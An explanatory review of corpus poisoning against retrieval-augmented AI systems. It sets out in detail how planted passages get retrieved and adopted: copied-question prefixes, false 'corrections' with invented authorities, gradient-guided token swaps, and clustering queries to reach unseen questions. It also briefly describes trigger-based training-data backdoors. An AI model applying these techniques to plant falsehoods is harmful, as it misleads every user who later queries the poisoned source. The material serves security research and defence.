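# Corpus poisoning: planting false knowledge in the sources that AI systems retrieve

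## How retrieval-augmented answering works and where false documents enter

Corpus poisoning is an attack on AI systems that look things up before they answer. The attacker adds documents to the collection that the system searches, or to the part of the web that will later supply that collection, so that the system repeats a chosen falsehood, takes one side of a dispute or declines to answer. The attacker needs no access to the AI model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 135 studies from the literature up to the end of April 2026. Of these, 64 mainly propose attacks, and 42 of those plant material before any search takes place. Only four of the 56 defense papers mainly try to control what enters the collection. A language model did much of the screening before experts chose the final set, so the imbalance is more informative than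 the exact counts.

Corpus poisoning targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers a question by first fetching documents and then having a language model write from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. A language model on its own answers from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it is hard to correct or update a single fact in them. RAG adds a second store of knowledge, a corpus of ordinary text, which may be a company's private files, a copy of Wikipedia or the searchable web.

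### One question from start to finish

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack of planting a false answer to a chosen question. In one of its examples, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook", long the head of Apple. The correct answer is Sam Altman, whom TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) names as CEO.

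Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts every document into passages, the units that the system can retrieve. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in their system) that represents the text. They trained the encoders on pairs of questions and relevant passages, so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar embeddings even when they share few words. A question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can therefore match a passage about its "villain", which a keyword search would tend to miss.

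When the question arrives, a question encoder turns it into a list of the same length. The retriever, the component that ranks passages, scores every passage p against the question q:

s(q, p) = f(q) · g(p)

Here f(q) is the embedding of the question and g(p) the embedding of the passage. The dot is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Some systems use the cosine instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. If every vector has length 1, the two measures agree. The retriever then keeps the k highest-scoring passages from the corpus D, the top-k set:

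Rₖ(q; D) = { p in D : fewer than k passages in D score higher than p }

(This assumes no ties.) Zou and colleagues used k = 5 by default; Karpukhin and colleagues had 20 to 100 in mind.

A toy case with two-number embeddings shows how a planted passage gets retrieved. Suppose the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), k is 2, and the corpus holds three genuine passages, A, B and C. The attacker adds a fourth passage, P.

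| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: a profile of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.936 |
| B: a news report that quotes Altman as chief executive | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.800 |
| C: a history of Apple that mentions Tim Cook | (1, 0) | 0.600 |
| P: a planted passage claiming that Cook runs OpenAI | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.960 |

Before the attack, the top two are A and B, and both point to Altman. Afterwards, they are P and A. The accurate report B is still in the corpus, unaltered, but it no longer reaches the language model. Another planted passage with the embedding (0.352, 0.936) would also score 0.960 and push out A, so the model would receive only the false claim.

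To be retrieved, a planted passage only has to beat the k-th best honest score, which is 0.800 here. Ten million more passages about botany would not raise that threshold. A larger corpus protects a question only to the extent that it holds more good passages on that question, so the threshold may be low for an obscure topic. Nothing in the formula measures truth. The encoders learn from training what an answer to a question looks like, and a false answer can look the same as a true one.

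In the last step, the system pastes the k passages and the question into a prompt, the text from which the language model writes its reply. Zou and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to answer briefly from the information in the passages and to reply "I don't know" if it could not find the answer. This instruction is a sensible guard against invented answers, but it also directs the model towards whatever the retriever fetched. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on filtering out planted passages, states that RAG "trusts retrieved evidence by default".

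Lewis and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on the documents it retrieves. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model about them using a Wikipedia copy from each date. With the matching copy, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. They presented this as an advantage because operators could update the system without retraining it, and they described the document store as "human-writable". An attacker who can write to the store can change the system's answers in the same way.

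The 2020 model did not depend entirely on retrieved passages. On one set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it drew partly on its parameters. It had 400 million parameters, which is small by present standards, and its results do not show how readily a much larger model accepts a passage that contradicts its training. That has to be measured for each model.

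### Where the planted text comes in

Xu and colleagues divide the pipeline into six stages: outside sources, indexing (which turns the sources into passages and embeddings), retrieval, prompt assembly, answer generation, and delivery along with any later repair. Corpus poisoning acts at the first stage. Zou and colleagues list several ways to plant false documents: editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or a malicious website that a crawler will collect, or, for a company's private store, having an insider add a file. These routes differ greatly in difficulty, and the comparative studies address which sources real attackers can reach.

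After planting a passage, the attacker has nothing more to do. The system indexes and ranks the passage like any other, and it stays available to all users until someone removes it.

### Three things that corpus poisoning is not

Corpus poisoning is most often confused with the poisoning of training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

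The widely quoted figure of 250 is easy to misapply to corpus poisoning, because it is the number of documents it took to change a model's parameters. In corpus poisoning the parameters stay the same and the falsehood sits in a document, so it can take effect as soon as the system indexes that document, and deleting the document removes it. The number of planted passages needed depends on k and on the genuine passages competing to be retrieved for the same question. Souly and colleagues also planted a malfunction and a few other behaviors, not a false fact. Anthropic cautions, in its own account of the study, that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Training-data poisoning and corpus poisoning can still share a route, because a page on the public web may end up in both training data and search results.

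Prompt injection also uses text that the system retrieves, but that text gives the model an instruction, while corpus poisoning supplies a false claim. In the running example, an injected passage would tell the model to reply "Tim Cook", and a poisoned one would report, like a news item, that Cook had taken the job. *ToxicRAG* (2026), an attack paper, marks this difference with the phrase "declarative misinformation", and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, also lists the two as separate threats. A defense that filters retrieved text for commands will miss a passage that contains only statements, and a model that reliably ignores instructions in retrieved text may still treat its claims as true.

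In practice, poisoning and injection overlap. An injected instruction must also rank in the top-k results to have any effect, and Xu and colleagues classify several attacks that hide commands in planted documents primarily as poisoning and secondarily as injection.

False passages can also enter a source through honest error. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that no external source is likely to be entirely factual, and their own mismatched Wikipedia copies show how an outdated source produces wrong answers without an attacker. The retriever treats mistaken and planted passages the same way, but an attacker picks the question and the answer, writes the passage to rank highly, and can plant several that agree with one another. A wrong answer from a deployed assistant is therefore not by itself evidence of poisoning, even when the assistant cites a false page.

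### What an attacker wants and knows

Attacks aim at different results. In the best-studied case the attacker fixes a target question and a target answer in advance, as with "Tim Cook". Others want to tilt the answers on a topic, for instance towards one brand, or to make the system refuse questions that it could have answered. Xu and colleagues use the standard terms of computer security here: a false or slanted answer violates integrity, a refusal violates availability. (Attacks that extract private documents from the corpus violate confidentiality and need no planted text.)

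They also separate attacks on a fixed list of known questions from attacks on questions the attacker cannot foresee. They put 31 of their 64 attack papers in the second group, though some of those papers concern extraction. Unforeseen questions are harder to attack because a planted passage must match many wordings instead of one. Such questions are also closer to ordinary use, in which people phrase things as they like.

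Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the internal parameters of the retriever or model, and can therefore calculate which changes to a passage would raise its score. A black-box attacker cannot read those parameters. Zou and colleagues use "white-box" to mean access to the retriever alone, and their attacker never sees the corpus or queries the language model. Their black-box attacker cannot query the retriever either, while other black-box attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues learn from the system's responses. White-box access can be realistic because many retrievers are public. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions about a user's own files and had a default retriever that anyone could download.

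### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. With M target questions q₁ to q_M, target answers a₁ to a_M and a set Γ of planted passages, it is

ASR = (1/M) × (number of i for which the answer to qᵢ, written from Rₖ(qᵢ; D ∪ Γ), is aᵢ)

where D ∪ Γ is the corpus with the planted passages added. The awkward word is "is". Zou and colleagues count a success when the target answer appears anywhere in the reply, a rule under which "Tim Cook does not run OpenAI" would pass. They checked the rule by reading the replies themselves. In eight of ten comparisons the human count came out lower, by at most eight percentage points, so the rule overstates somewhat without changing the picture. It would be riskier with models that discuss conflicting sources at length.

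An attack success rate also differs from a loss of accuracy. On one of the question sets, the system answered only 70% of the target questions correctly before any attack, so some of the answers the attack changed were already wrong.

Precision, recall and F1 separately measure retrieval success. Precision is the share of the top-k passages that are planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that reach the top-k. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the toy case with one planted passage, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67.

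A high retrieval score doesn't guarantee that an attack works. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of the target question, the retriever fetched them every time, for an F1 of 1.0, but the system gave the target answer to only 3% of questions because the copies contained no claim for the model to adopt. An attack's success rate is therefore roughly the chance that the planted text is retrieved multiplied by the chance that the model then adopts its claim. An experiment that puts the false passage straight into the prompt measures only the chance of adoption, so its success rate will tend to be higher than an attacker could achieve against a working retriever.

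### Kinds of evidence

Research on corpus poisoning ranges from experiments on a frozen copy of Wikipedia to pages that researchers publish on the live web, and a figure from one kind of study rarely applies to another. Zou and colleagues tested PaLM 2, GPT-4 and other models of that generation, so their attack success rates are also weak evidence about systems in use in 2026.

| Kind of evidence | Question it bears on | What it leaves open |
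|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | Can planted text change the answer when researchers control the corpus, the retriever and the model? | Whether an outsider could plant the text |
| Simulations | What happens to answers as machine-written falsehoods fill more of a corpus? | Whether real collections fill up that way |
| Comparative studies | Which attacks still work under common and more realistic conditions? | Conditions that the comparison omits |
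| Field tests on the live web | Can a newly published false page reach the answers of a deployed assistant? | How often this happens on well-covered topics |
| Audits of deployed assistants | How often do assistants repeat known false claims? | Whether anyone planted the claim, and whether it came through retrieval or training |
| Mathematical proofs | How many planted passages can a method withstand, whatever they contain? | Whether attackers stay below that number |
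| Retests of defenses | Does a defense hold up in other hands, or against an attacker who knows it? | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |

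## Laboratory attacks that plant a false answer to one question

Most laboratory experiments on corpus poisoning share one design. Researchers take a fixed corpus, choose a question and a wrong answer, add their own passages, and compare the system's replies before and after. Zou and colleagues set this pattern with PoisonedRAG, first posted in 2024. Later attacks on single questions tend to reuse its question sets and its default of five retrieved passages, and several try to outperform it.

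### How PoisonedRAG builds a passage

The attacker has M target questions, a target answer for each, and can plant N passages per question. Zou and colleagues write the task as an optimization problem in which the attacker chooses the set Γ of M × N passages that maximizes the attack success rate.

The attacker that Zou and colleagues describe cannot solve this problem directly, because he can neither read the corpus D nor query the model. Even if he had the model's parameters, the computation would take a lot of compute and the resulting text might not work on other models. So they replace the problem with two conditions on each passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage must reach the top-k for the target question. The generation condition is that the model must give the target answer when that passage is the only one in the prompt. A real prompt will contain other passages too,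 but they reason that a passage which produces the target answer alone is more likely to produce it alongside others. Much of the later work examines how far that holds.

A passage that meets one condition may fail the other. A bare copy of the question ranks very well but gives the model no false answer to repeat, while a smooth news item about Tim Cook may not resemble the question enough to rank. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text end to end, written P = S ⊕ I. The retrieval part S raises the retrieval score, and the claim part I states the falsehood.

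GPT-4 first writes the claim part, about 30 words supporting the target answer. A model then answers the question from those words alone. If the model gives a different answer, GPT-4 tries again, up to 50 times. This took 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the question set. For the OpenAI question, GPT-4 wrote a short item about a surprise change of leadership in 2024.

The retrieval part, S, depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box version, S is the target question itself, on the assumption that no other text is more similar to it. In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and uses the retriever's parameters to choose, step by step, word swaps that should raise the score f(q) · g(S ⊕ I). This took about 26 seconds per passage and left S close to gibberish. A method that only substitutes synonyms kept the text more readable but took 64 to 77 seconds.

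### Five passages among millions

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from more than one article, has 5,233,329. MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 passages from web pages gathered through Bing. From each set they drew 100 questions with a definite answer, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and checked the wrong answers by hand. They planted five passages per question. They tested eight models, which were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three versions of Vicuna.

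With PaLM 2, the black-box attack produced the target answer for 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 99% of HotpotQA's and 91% of MS-MARCO's. Across all eight models and all three sets it stayed between 88% and 99%. White-box access helped less than one might expect. It put more planted passages into the top five, but success ranged from 74% to 99% and was sometimes lower than in the black-box version. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps damage the meaning of the passage, and that the copied question may itself help the model connect the claim to what the user asked. (The claim part alone, with no question attached, reached 69% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA. The retests of defenses come back to this.)

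Five planted passages in a corpus of 2,681,468 amount to 1.86 per million, or about 0.0002%. This often-repeated figure makes the attack seem more surprising than it is, because the model reads only the top five passages retrieved. On average, 4.8 of those were planted, so 96% of what the model read was false.

A larger corpus made little difference to the attack. Zou and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test on the 21-million-passage Wikipedia corpus from Karpukhin and colleagues, which is nearly eight times as large as the original corpus, and still planted five passages per question. The planted share fell to about 0.24 per million passages, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 95%.

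The attack also has little effect on other questions. In a test of 1,000 of them, the system retrieved the black-box passages for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checks a poisoned system with ordinary test questions would probably not notice the attack.

### How many planted passages it takes

Attack success depended on both the number of planted passages, N, and the number retrieved, k, which is consistent with the idea that the planted share of the top-k is what matters. With k fixed at five, success rose as N grew to five and then leveled off, because only five passages can reach the model. With N fixed at five, success stayed high up to k = 5 and then fell, because every further slot went to an unplanted passage. Success fell more slowly than the planted share did. At k = 50, when about one in ten retrieved passages was planted, the black-box attack still succeeded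 on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

Zou and colleagues also fixed the mixture directly, putting a set number of planted passages among the five that the model received. For the black-box version, the success rates were:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
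| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those that support the correct answer. They argue that getting several passages into a corpus for every question takes too much effort, and that a cluster of similar texts is easier to detect. To measure how many correct passages an attacker must compete with, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five passages for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. Few queries had four passages that supported the correct answer, and most had fewer than three.

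Taken literally, "only" is too strong. In the table above, a single planted passage among five produced the target answer about half the time, and two did so for roughly two-thirds of questions or more. Zhang and colleagues' count suggests why. An honest passage can be on topic without stating the answer, so one false passage may be contradicted by only one or two others, or by none. The table doesn't control for this. A fair test of the majority objection has to fix the number of passages that give the correct answer.

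Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Shot Dominance*. They took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, altered the answer in genuine supporting documents, and mixed these with documents that gave the right answer. GPT-4o gave the false answer to 17.9% of questions when half the documents were correct, 7.6% when two-thirds were, and 2.5% when three-quarters were. The objection is therefore roughly right for a plain false statement, at least where the model also has the correct answer from its training.

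### One passage against several

Three attacks aim to succeed with one planted passage per question by changing what the passage claims about its rivals.

Zhang and colleagues' attack, CorruptRAG, keeps the copied question, but its claim part deliberately mentions the correct answer and describes it as outdated, in addition to asserting the target answer. In PoisonedRAG, the correct answer sometimes appeared in a planted passage by accident, and the attack failed. One such passage claimed that the acetate ion was now called the "sulfate ion", and GPT-3.5 still replied "acetate".

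One version of the attack uses a fixed template, and another has GPT-4o-mini rewrite the template as ordinary prose. The rewriting is meant to make the attack work on related questions too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage claiming that we live in the 19th century. The template version controls the answer to "What century do we live in?" but not to "Are we living in the 19th century?", and the prose version is supposed to control both.

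On GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. Black-box PoisonedRAG, limited to one passage, succeeded on 52% to 83%. A planted command to give the target answer did somewhat better, at 64% to 95%, but at least one version of CorruptRAG beat it in every pairing of model and question set, so a false correction worked better than a command. CorruptRAG's success rate also stayed about the same when k rose from 5 to 30, whereas PoisonedRAG weakens over that range.

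AuthChain, an attack by Chang and colleagues, uses two other devices. The first is a chain of evidence that covers every person, place and relation in the question, so that one planted passage fully answers a question that genuine passages each answer only in part. The second is an appearance of authority, created by attributing the claim to a suitable institution and giving it a recent date. Averaged over six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3-0324, the attack succeeded 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. On average, each device alone beat one-passage PoisonedRAG by roughly 10 percentage points or more, and the two together beat either alone by about 18.

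*ToxicRAG* combines the correction with the authorities in one passage, which gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and lists bodies that now agree on the new one. For the question of who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility* (Greg Wise), the passage would describe newly found studio contracts and list several film archives that now credit Hugh Grant. In tests on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, success rates ranged from 61% to 91%, and the margin over the best rival ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points.

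Those margins deserve little weight. The Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, one for each target question, so nearly half of its passages were false. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, a planted passage reached the top five for only 66% of questions, and the success rate was 61% to 63%, so retrieval seems to have limited success. The paper also reports two success rates, 88% and 71%, for nominally the same set-up, Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. Every figure comes from a single run, and that 17-point gap is larger than any of the margins.

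### Why a correction can beat a majority

Suppose three of the five retrieved passages name Sam Altman as head of OpenAI and one names Tim Cook. If the Cook passage simply states its claim, it contradicts the other three, and both the count and the model's training favor Altman. If it instead says that Altman held the post but has left, the Altman passages no longer contradict it, because they could be older articles. Ten more of them would fit the story just as well. The honest passages don't rebut the claim, because a journalist writing a profile of Altman has no reason to deny that Cook replaced him.

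Models are given retrieved text largely to provide newer information, so a preference for the newer of two claims is not a flaw in itself. But the model usually has no evidence of a passage's date or source except what the passage states. An attacker can easily name an institution in the text, which makes the claim look verified when nobody has checked it.

The best evidence for the effect of authority comes from the same 118 questions. Chang and colleagues added marks of authority to their false documents and ran the mixtures again. With three-quarters of the documents correct, the share of questions to which GPT-4o gave the false answer rose from 2.5% to 46.1%. It rose from 16.8% to 42.9% for GPT-4 and from 7.6% to 47.0% for GPT-3.5. The effect is large in all three models, but rewriting a document to add an institution may also change its length and wording, so this does not isolate the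 effect of the institution's name.

In attacks framed as corrections, Zhang and colleagues deleted the key words ("outdated", "latest" and two others) one at a time. The attack still worked, which suggests that the framing matters more than any single word. In *ToxicRAG*, varying the number of invented authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference.

These techniques can also strengthen true answers. When Chang and colleagues gave correct documents the evidence-chain structure, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 75.7% with three-quarters of the documents false. An accurate page is harder to displace when it answers the whole question in one place.

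### Optimizing the text by machine

The one-passage attacks above are careful writing, mostly by a language model following instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint-GCG*, instead search for a string of characters that serves both conditions at once. Their attacker can read the parameters of the retriever and of the answering model, and can see which passages the system retrieves. Starting from a planted passage, the search repeatedly replaces pieces of an added string so as to lower a combined loss:

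loss = (1 − α) × 1[planted passage in top-k] × L_gen + α × L_ret

The factor 1[…] equals 1 when the planted passage reaches the top-k and 0 otherwise. L_ret is the negative of the cosine similarity between question and passage, so it falls as the passage ranks better. L_gen is −log of the probability that the model gives the target answer from the passages actually retrieved. The weight α shifts between them according to the lead that the planted passage has over the best honest one, measured in units of the average gap between neighboring passages in the top-k:

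α = 1 / (1 + e^lead)

If the planted passage is level with the best honest one, α is 0.5. With a lead of two gaps, α falls to 0.12, and nearly all the effort goes into the answer. This is hard to do because the two models split text into different units, so changes evaluated with the retriever's parameters don't line up with changes evaluated with the language model's. Wang and colleagues built a translation between the two. Removing it lowered the success rate by only about 2 percentage points on average, so it is not the main source of the attack's strength.

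With typically one passage per question, Joint-GCG succeeded 87% to 99% of the time on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B, against 27% to 60% for the same passages before optimization. Most of the gain disappears when the attacker knows less. When Wang and colleagues replaced the real retrieved passages with a synthetic set during optimization, success on MS-MARCO with Llama 3 fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% for the unoptimized text. Strings tuned for Llama 3 reached 41% on Qwen2. On GPT-4o, whose parameters are not public, tuning added 2 percentage points. Joint-GCG is therefore mainly a threat to systems built from public components that an attacker can copy.

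In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticize laboratory attacks for skipping the step where the operator cuts documents into chunks. Benchmark passages are so short that a planted text is indexed whole, but on a real web page it may be split. PoisonedRAG's ablations indicate that the piece with the copied question would then rank well but lack the false claim, while the piece with the claim would rank worse. Hu and colleagues report that the effectiveness of existing attacks collapses under such processing, and that even a slight rewording of the user's question can halve it.

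To solve this problem for the attacker, they fine-tune a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B in one case, to write the planted text. They reward the model when its text resembles the question, both in shared words and in embeddings from several retrievers; leads a stand-in model to give the target answer; still works after being reworded or split into chunks in unknown ways; and reads naturally. The attacker never interacts with the target system. Under these conditions, Hu and colleagues report a gain over purpose-built attacks of up to 1.68 times for false answers.

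The papers disagree about the effect of rewording the question. Chang and colleagues also tested AuthChain on paraphrased questions and found a loss of at most 6 percentage points, with a small gain on some models. Rewording may affect a passage less if it covers everything in the question than if it copies the question.

### The attacks side by side

| Attack | Planted passages per question | What the attacker needs to know | Models that wrote the answers | Attack success rate |
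|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | The question | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2, Vicuna | 88–99% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 5 | The question and the retriever's parameters | The same | 74–99% |
| CorruptRAG (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | The question and its correct answer | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo | 84–98% |
| AuthChain (Chang and colleagues) | 1 | The question | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 74–90% |
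| *ToxicRAG* | 1 | The question | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | 61–91%, on small sampled corpora |
| Joint-GCG (Wang and colleagues) | Typically 1 | Parameters of retriever and model, and the retrieved passages | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2-7B | 87–99% |
| Confundo (Hu and colleagues) | One short text inside a longer document | The question | Several RAG configurations | Up to 1.68 times that of earlier attacks |

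The last column is a poor guide to which attack is strongest. Several of these papers use one-passage PoisonedRAG as a baseline, but its score varies between them. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4o, the Contriever retriever and k = 5, Zhang and colleagues measured 61% for it and Chang and colleagues 25%. The two teams selected their questions differently, and sets of a hundred questions with machine-chosen wrong answers can evidently vary a lot in difficulty. CorruptRAG's template version scored 89% to 97% on Natural Questions in its own paper and 47% to 58% in *ToxicRAG*, which tested it on smaller models.

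Chang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also count an attack as successful whenever the target answer appears in the reply, while *ToxicRAG* uses a language model to judge whether the reply adopts the claim. The first rule is looser, which matters more here than it did for PoisonedRAG because a passage that mentions both answers makes a reply that mentions both more likely.

Across the papers, one well-written passage per question can be enough to make models up to early 2025 give the target answer to most questions. I would not rank the attacks more finely than that.

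### What a frozen corpus can and cannot establish

A frozen corpus lets researchers test the same model and retriever on the same questions with and without the planted passages, so those passages are the only likely cause of a changed answer. It also allows experiments that would be impossible on the live web, such as fixing exactly how many correct documents compete with a false one.

The freeze also means that nobody deletes a planted passage or publishes a denial, and the retriever's ranking never changes. On the web, a false report that OpenAI had replaced its chief executive would probably draw articles that name the rumor and refute it, and such articles are the biggest threat to a fake correction. Nobody may bother to refute a false answer to an obscure question, so the freeze distorts the results less there. The experiments also assume that the attacker has write access. Zou and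 colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, but none of their own edits had to survive on the real site.

The standard test also consists of one question, with no conversation before it, in wording that the attacker knew in advance. Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related conversation before the target question, and AuthChain's success on GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. Zou and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on an agent that composes its own searches over several steps, and success dropped to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets. Those rates are still high, though well below 97%, and the settings are closer to how people now use assistants. These tests don't include open-ended questions, where no single string counts as the wrong answer.

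The models tested are also dated. The most capable recent one in the one-passage studies, DeepSeek-V3-0324 from March 2025, gave AuthChain's target answer for 80% to 87% of questions. Only a new test can show whether a frontier model of 2026 would do the same.

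## Laboratory attacks that push a passage to the top for many questions

PoisonedRAG and its successors target questions the attacker already knows. Other researchers look for text that a dense retriever will rank highly for questions the attacker has never seen. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, planted a few passages, each built to match a large group of questions, and counted how often at least one of them reached the top 20 for new questions. This retrieval success rate measures only the ranking, unlike the attack success rate used so far, and no language model wrote an answer in their tests.

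### Aiming at the middle of a group of questions

The attacker can read the retriever's parameters and has a sample Q of the kind of questions that users ask. He looks for the passage a with the highest average score over the sample:

maximize over a: (1/|Q|) × Σ f(q) · g(a), summed over all q in Q

As before, f(q) and g(a) are the embeddings of the question and the passage. For the dot product, the average of the scores equals the score against the average:

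(1/|Q|) × Σ f(q) · g(a) = m · g(a), where m = (1/|Q|) × Σ f(q)

So the attacker only has to aim at one point, m, the center of the questions' embeddings.

A single center works poorly for a mixed set of questions, because the point midway between questions about basketball and questions about plant diseases may be close to neither. Zhong and colleagues therefore group the questions with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups by assigning each point to its nearest center, and build one passage per group. An attacker who can plant 50 passages makes 50 groups.

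### Finding the words

The center is easy to calculate, but finding a text whose embedding lands near it is hard, because the attacker can swap tokens (words or pieces of words) but not adjust them by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, there are about 10¹³⁵ possible 30-token sequences, far too many to try (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*).

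Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip, a method from 2018 for fooling text classifiers. It starts with a random passage from the corpus, picks one position at random, and estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the score there. Inside the encoder, every token t has its own vector e(t). The gradient ∇ lists how fast the score rises as each entry of that vector increases. The first-order estimate for replacing token t with token t′ is

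change in score ≈ (e(t′) − e(t)) · ∇

The term for the current token is the same for every candidate, so ranking the whole vocabulary takes one cheap multiplication, e(t′) · ∇.

In a toy example, two questions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their average is m = (0.8, 0.4). The passage has two tokens with the vectors (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which a simple encoder averages to (0.25, 0.75). The passage's average score across the two questions is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. Each token makes up half of the passage's embedding, so the gradient of this score with respect to the first token's vector is m/2 = (0.4, 0.2).

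| Candidate for the first token | Vector | Estimated change | New average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Y | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.32 | 0.82 |
| Z | (−1, 1) | −1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = −0.40 | 0.10 |

The attack would choose Y and move on to another position. The estimate is exact in this example because the encoder only takes an average. It is rough for real encoders, which have many layers in which each token changes the effect of the others. Su and colleagues found that it identified the best swap 9% of the time and one of the top ten 58% of the time. Zhong and colleagues therefore use it only to shortlist 100 tokens. They calculate the real score for each, keep the best one, and repeat this 5,000 times for a passage of 50 tokens. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG runs the same kind of search for a single target question.

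### How many questions a few passages reach

Zhong and colleagues attacked five retrievers. One of them, Contriever, is "unsupervised", meaning it was trained on plain text without labeled pairs of questions and passages. The other four were trained on such pairs. They were two versions of DPR, the retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues, as well as ANCE and Contriever-ms, which is Contriever with additional training on labeled MS-MARCO pairs.

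Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the same code two years later in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives the retrieval success rates on unseen Natural Questions queries for 1, 10 and 50 planted passages.

| Retriever | Original study: 1 / 10 / 50 passages | Reproduction: 1 / 10 / 50 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 98.1% / 99.4% | 80.1% / 97.2% / 99.2% |
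| Contriever-ms | 0.5% / 52.5% / 80.9% | 48.4% / 84.0% / 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% / 3.8% / 18.8% | 0.0% / 1.3% / 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several sets | 0.0% / 10.6% / 28.3% | 0.0% / 7.0% / 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 14.7% / 34.3% | 1.0% / 14.3% / 34.5% |

Zhong and colleagues inserted 500 passages, under 0.02% of the corpus, and got at least one into the top 20 results for at least half of the unseen questions with every retriever they tested. The top 20 is a generous measure of success against a system that passes only five passages to its model.

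The two studies mostly agree, except on Contriever-ms. Li and colleagues suspect that the original figure of 0.5% is a typing error and report that they asked but received no reply. The higher figure is more plausible because Su and colleagues also measured 58% for one HotFlip passage against Contriever-ms, though in a much smaller corpus. The original study contrasts a very vulnerable unsupervised retriever with more robust supervised ones, but Contriever-ms has had supervised training and is still very vulnerable. The clearest divide in the reproduced figures is between the two Contriever models and the rest, so labeled training can't be the whole explanation.

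The planted passages also worked on subjects they were not built for. Zhong and colleagues built 50 passages from Natural Questions queries and inserted them into other collections. Retrieval success was 94.1% on financial questions, 97.2% on questions from the website Quora, 90.0% on a COVID-19 research collection and 76.1% on scientific papers. All these results are for Contriever, so they do not show that such transfer is common.

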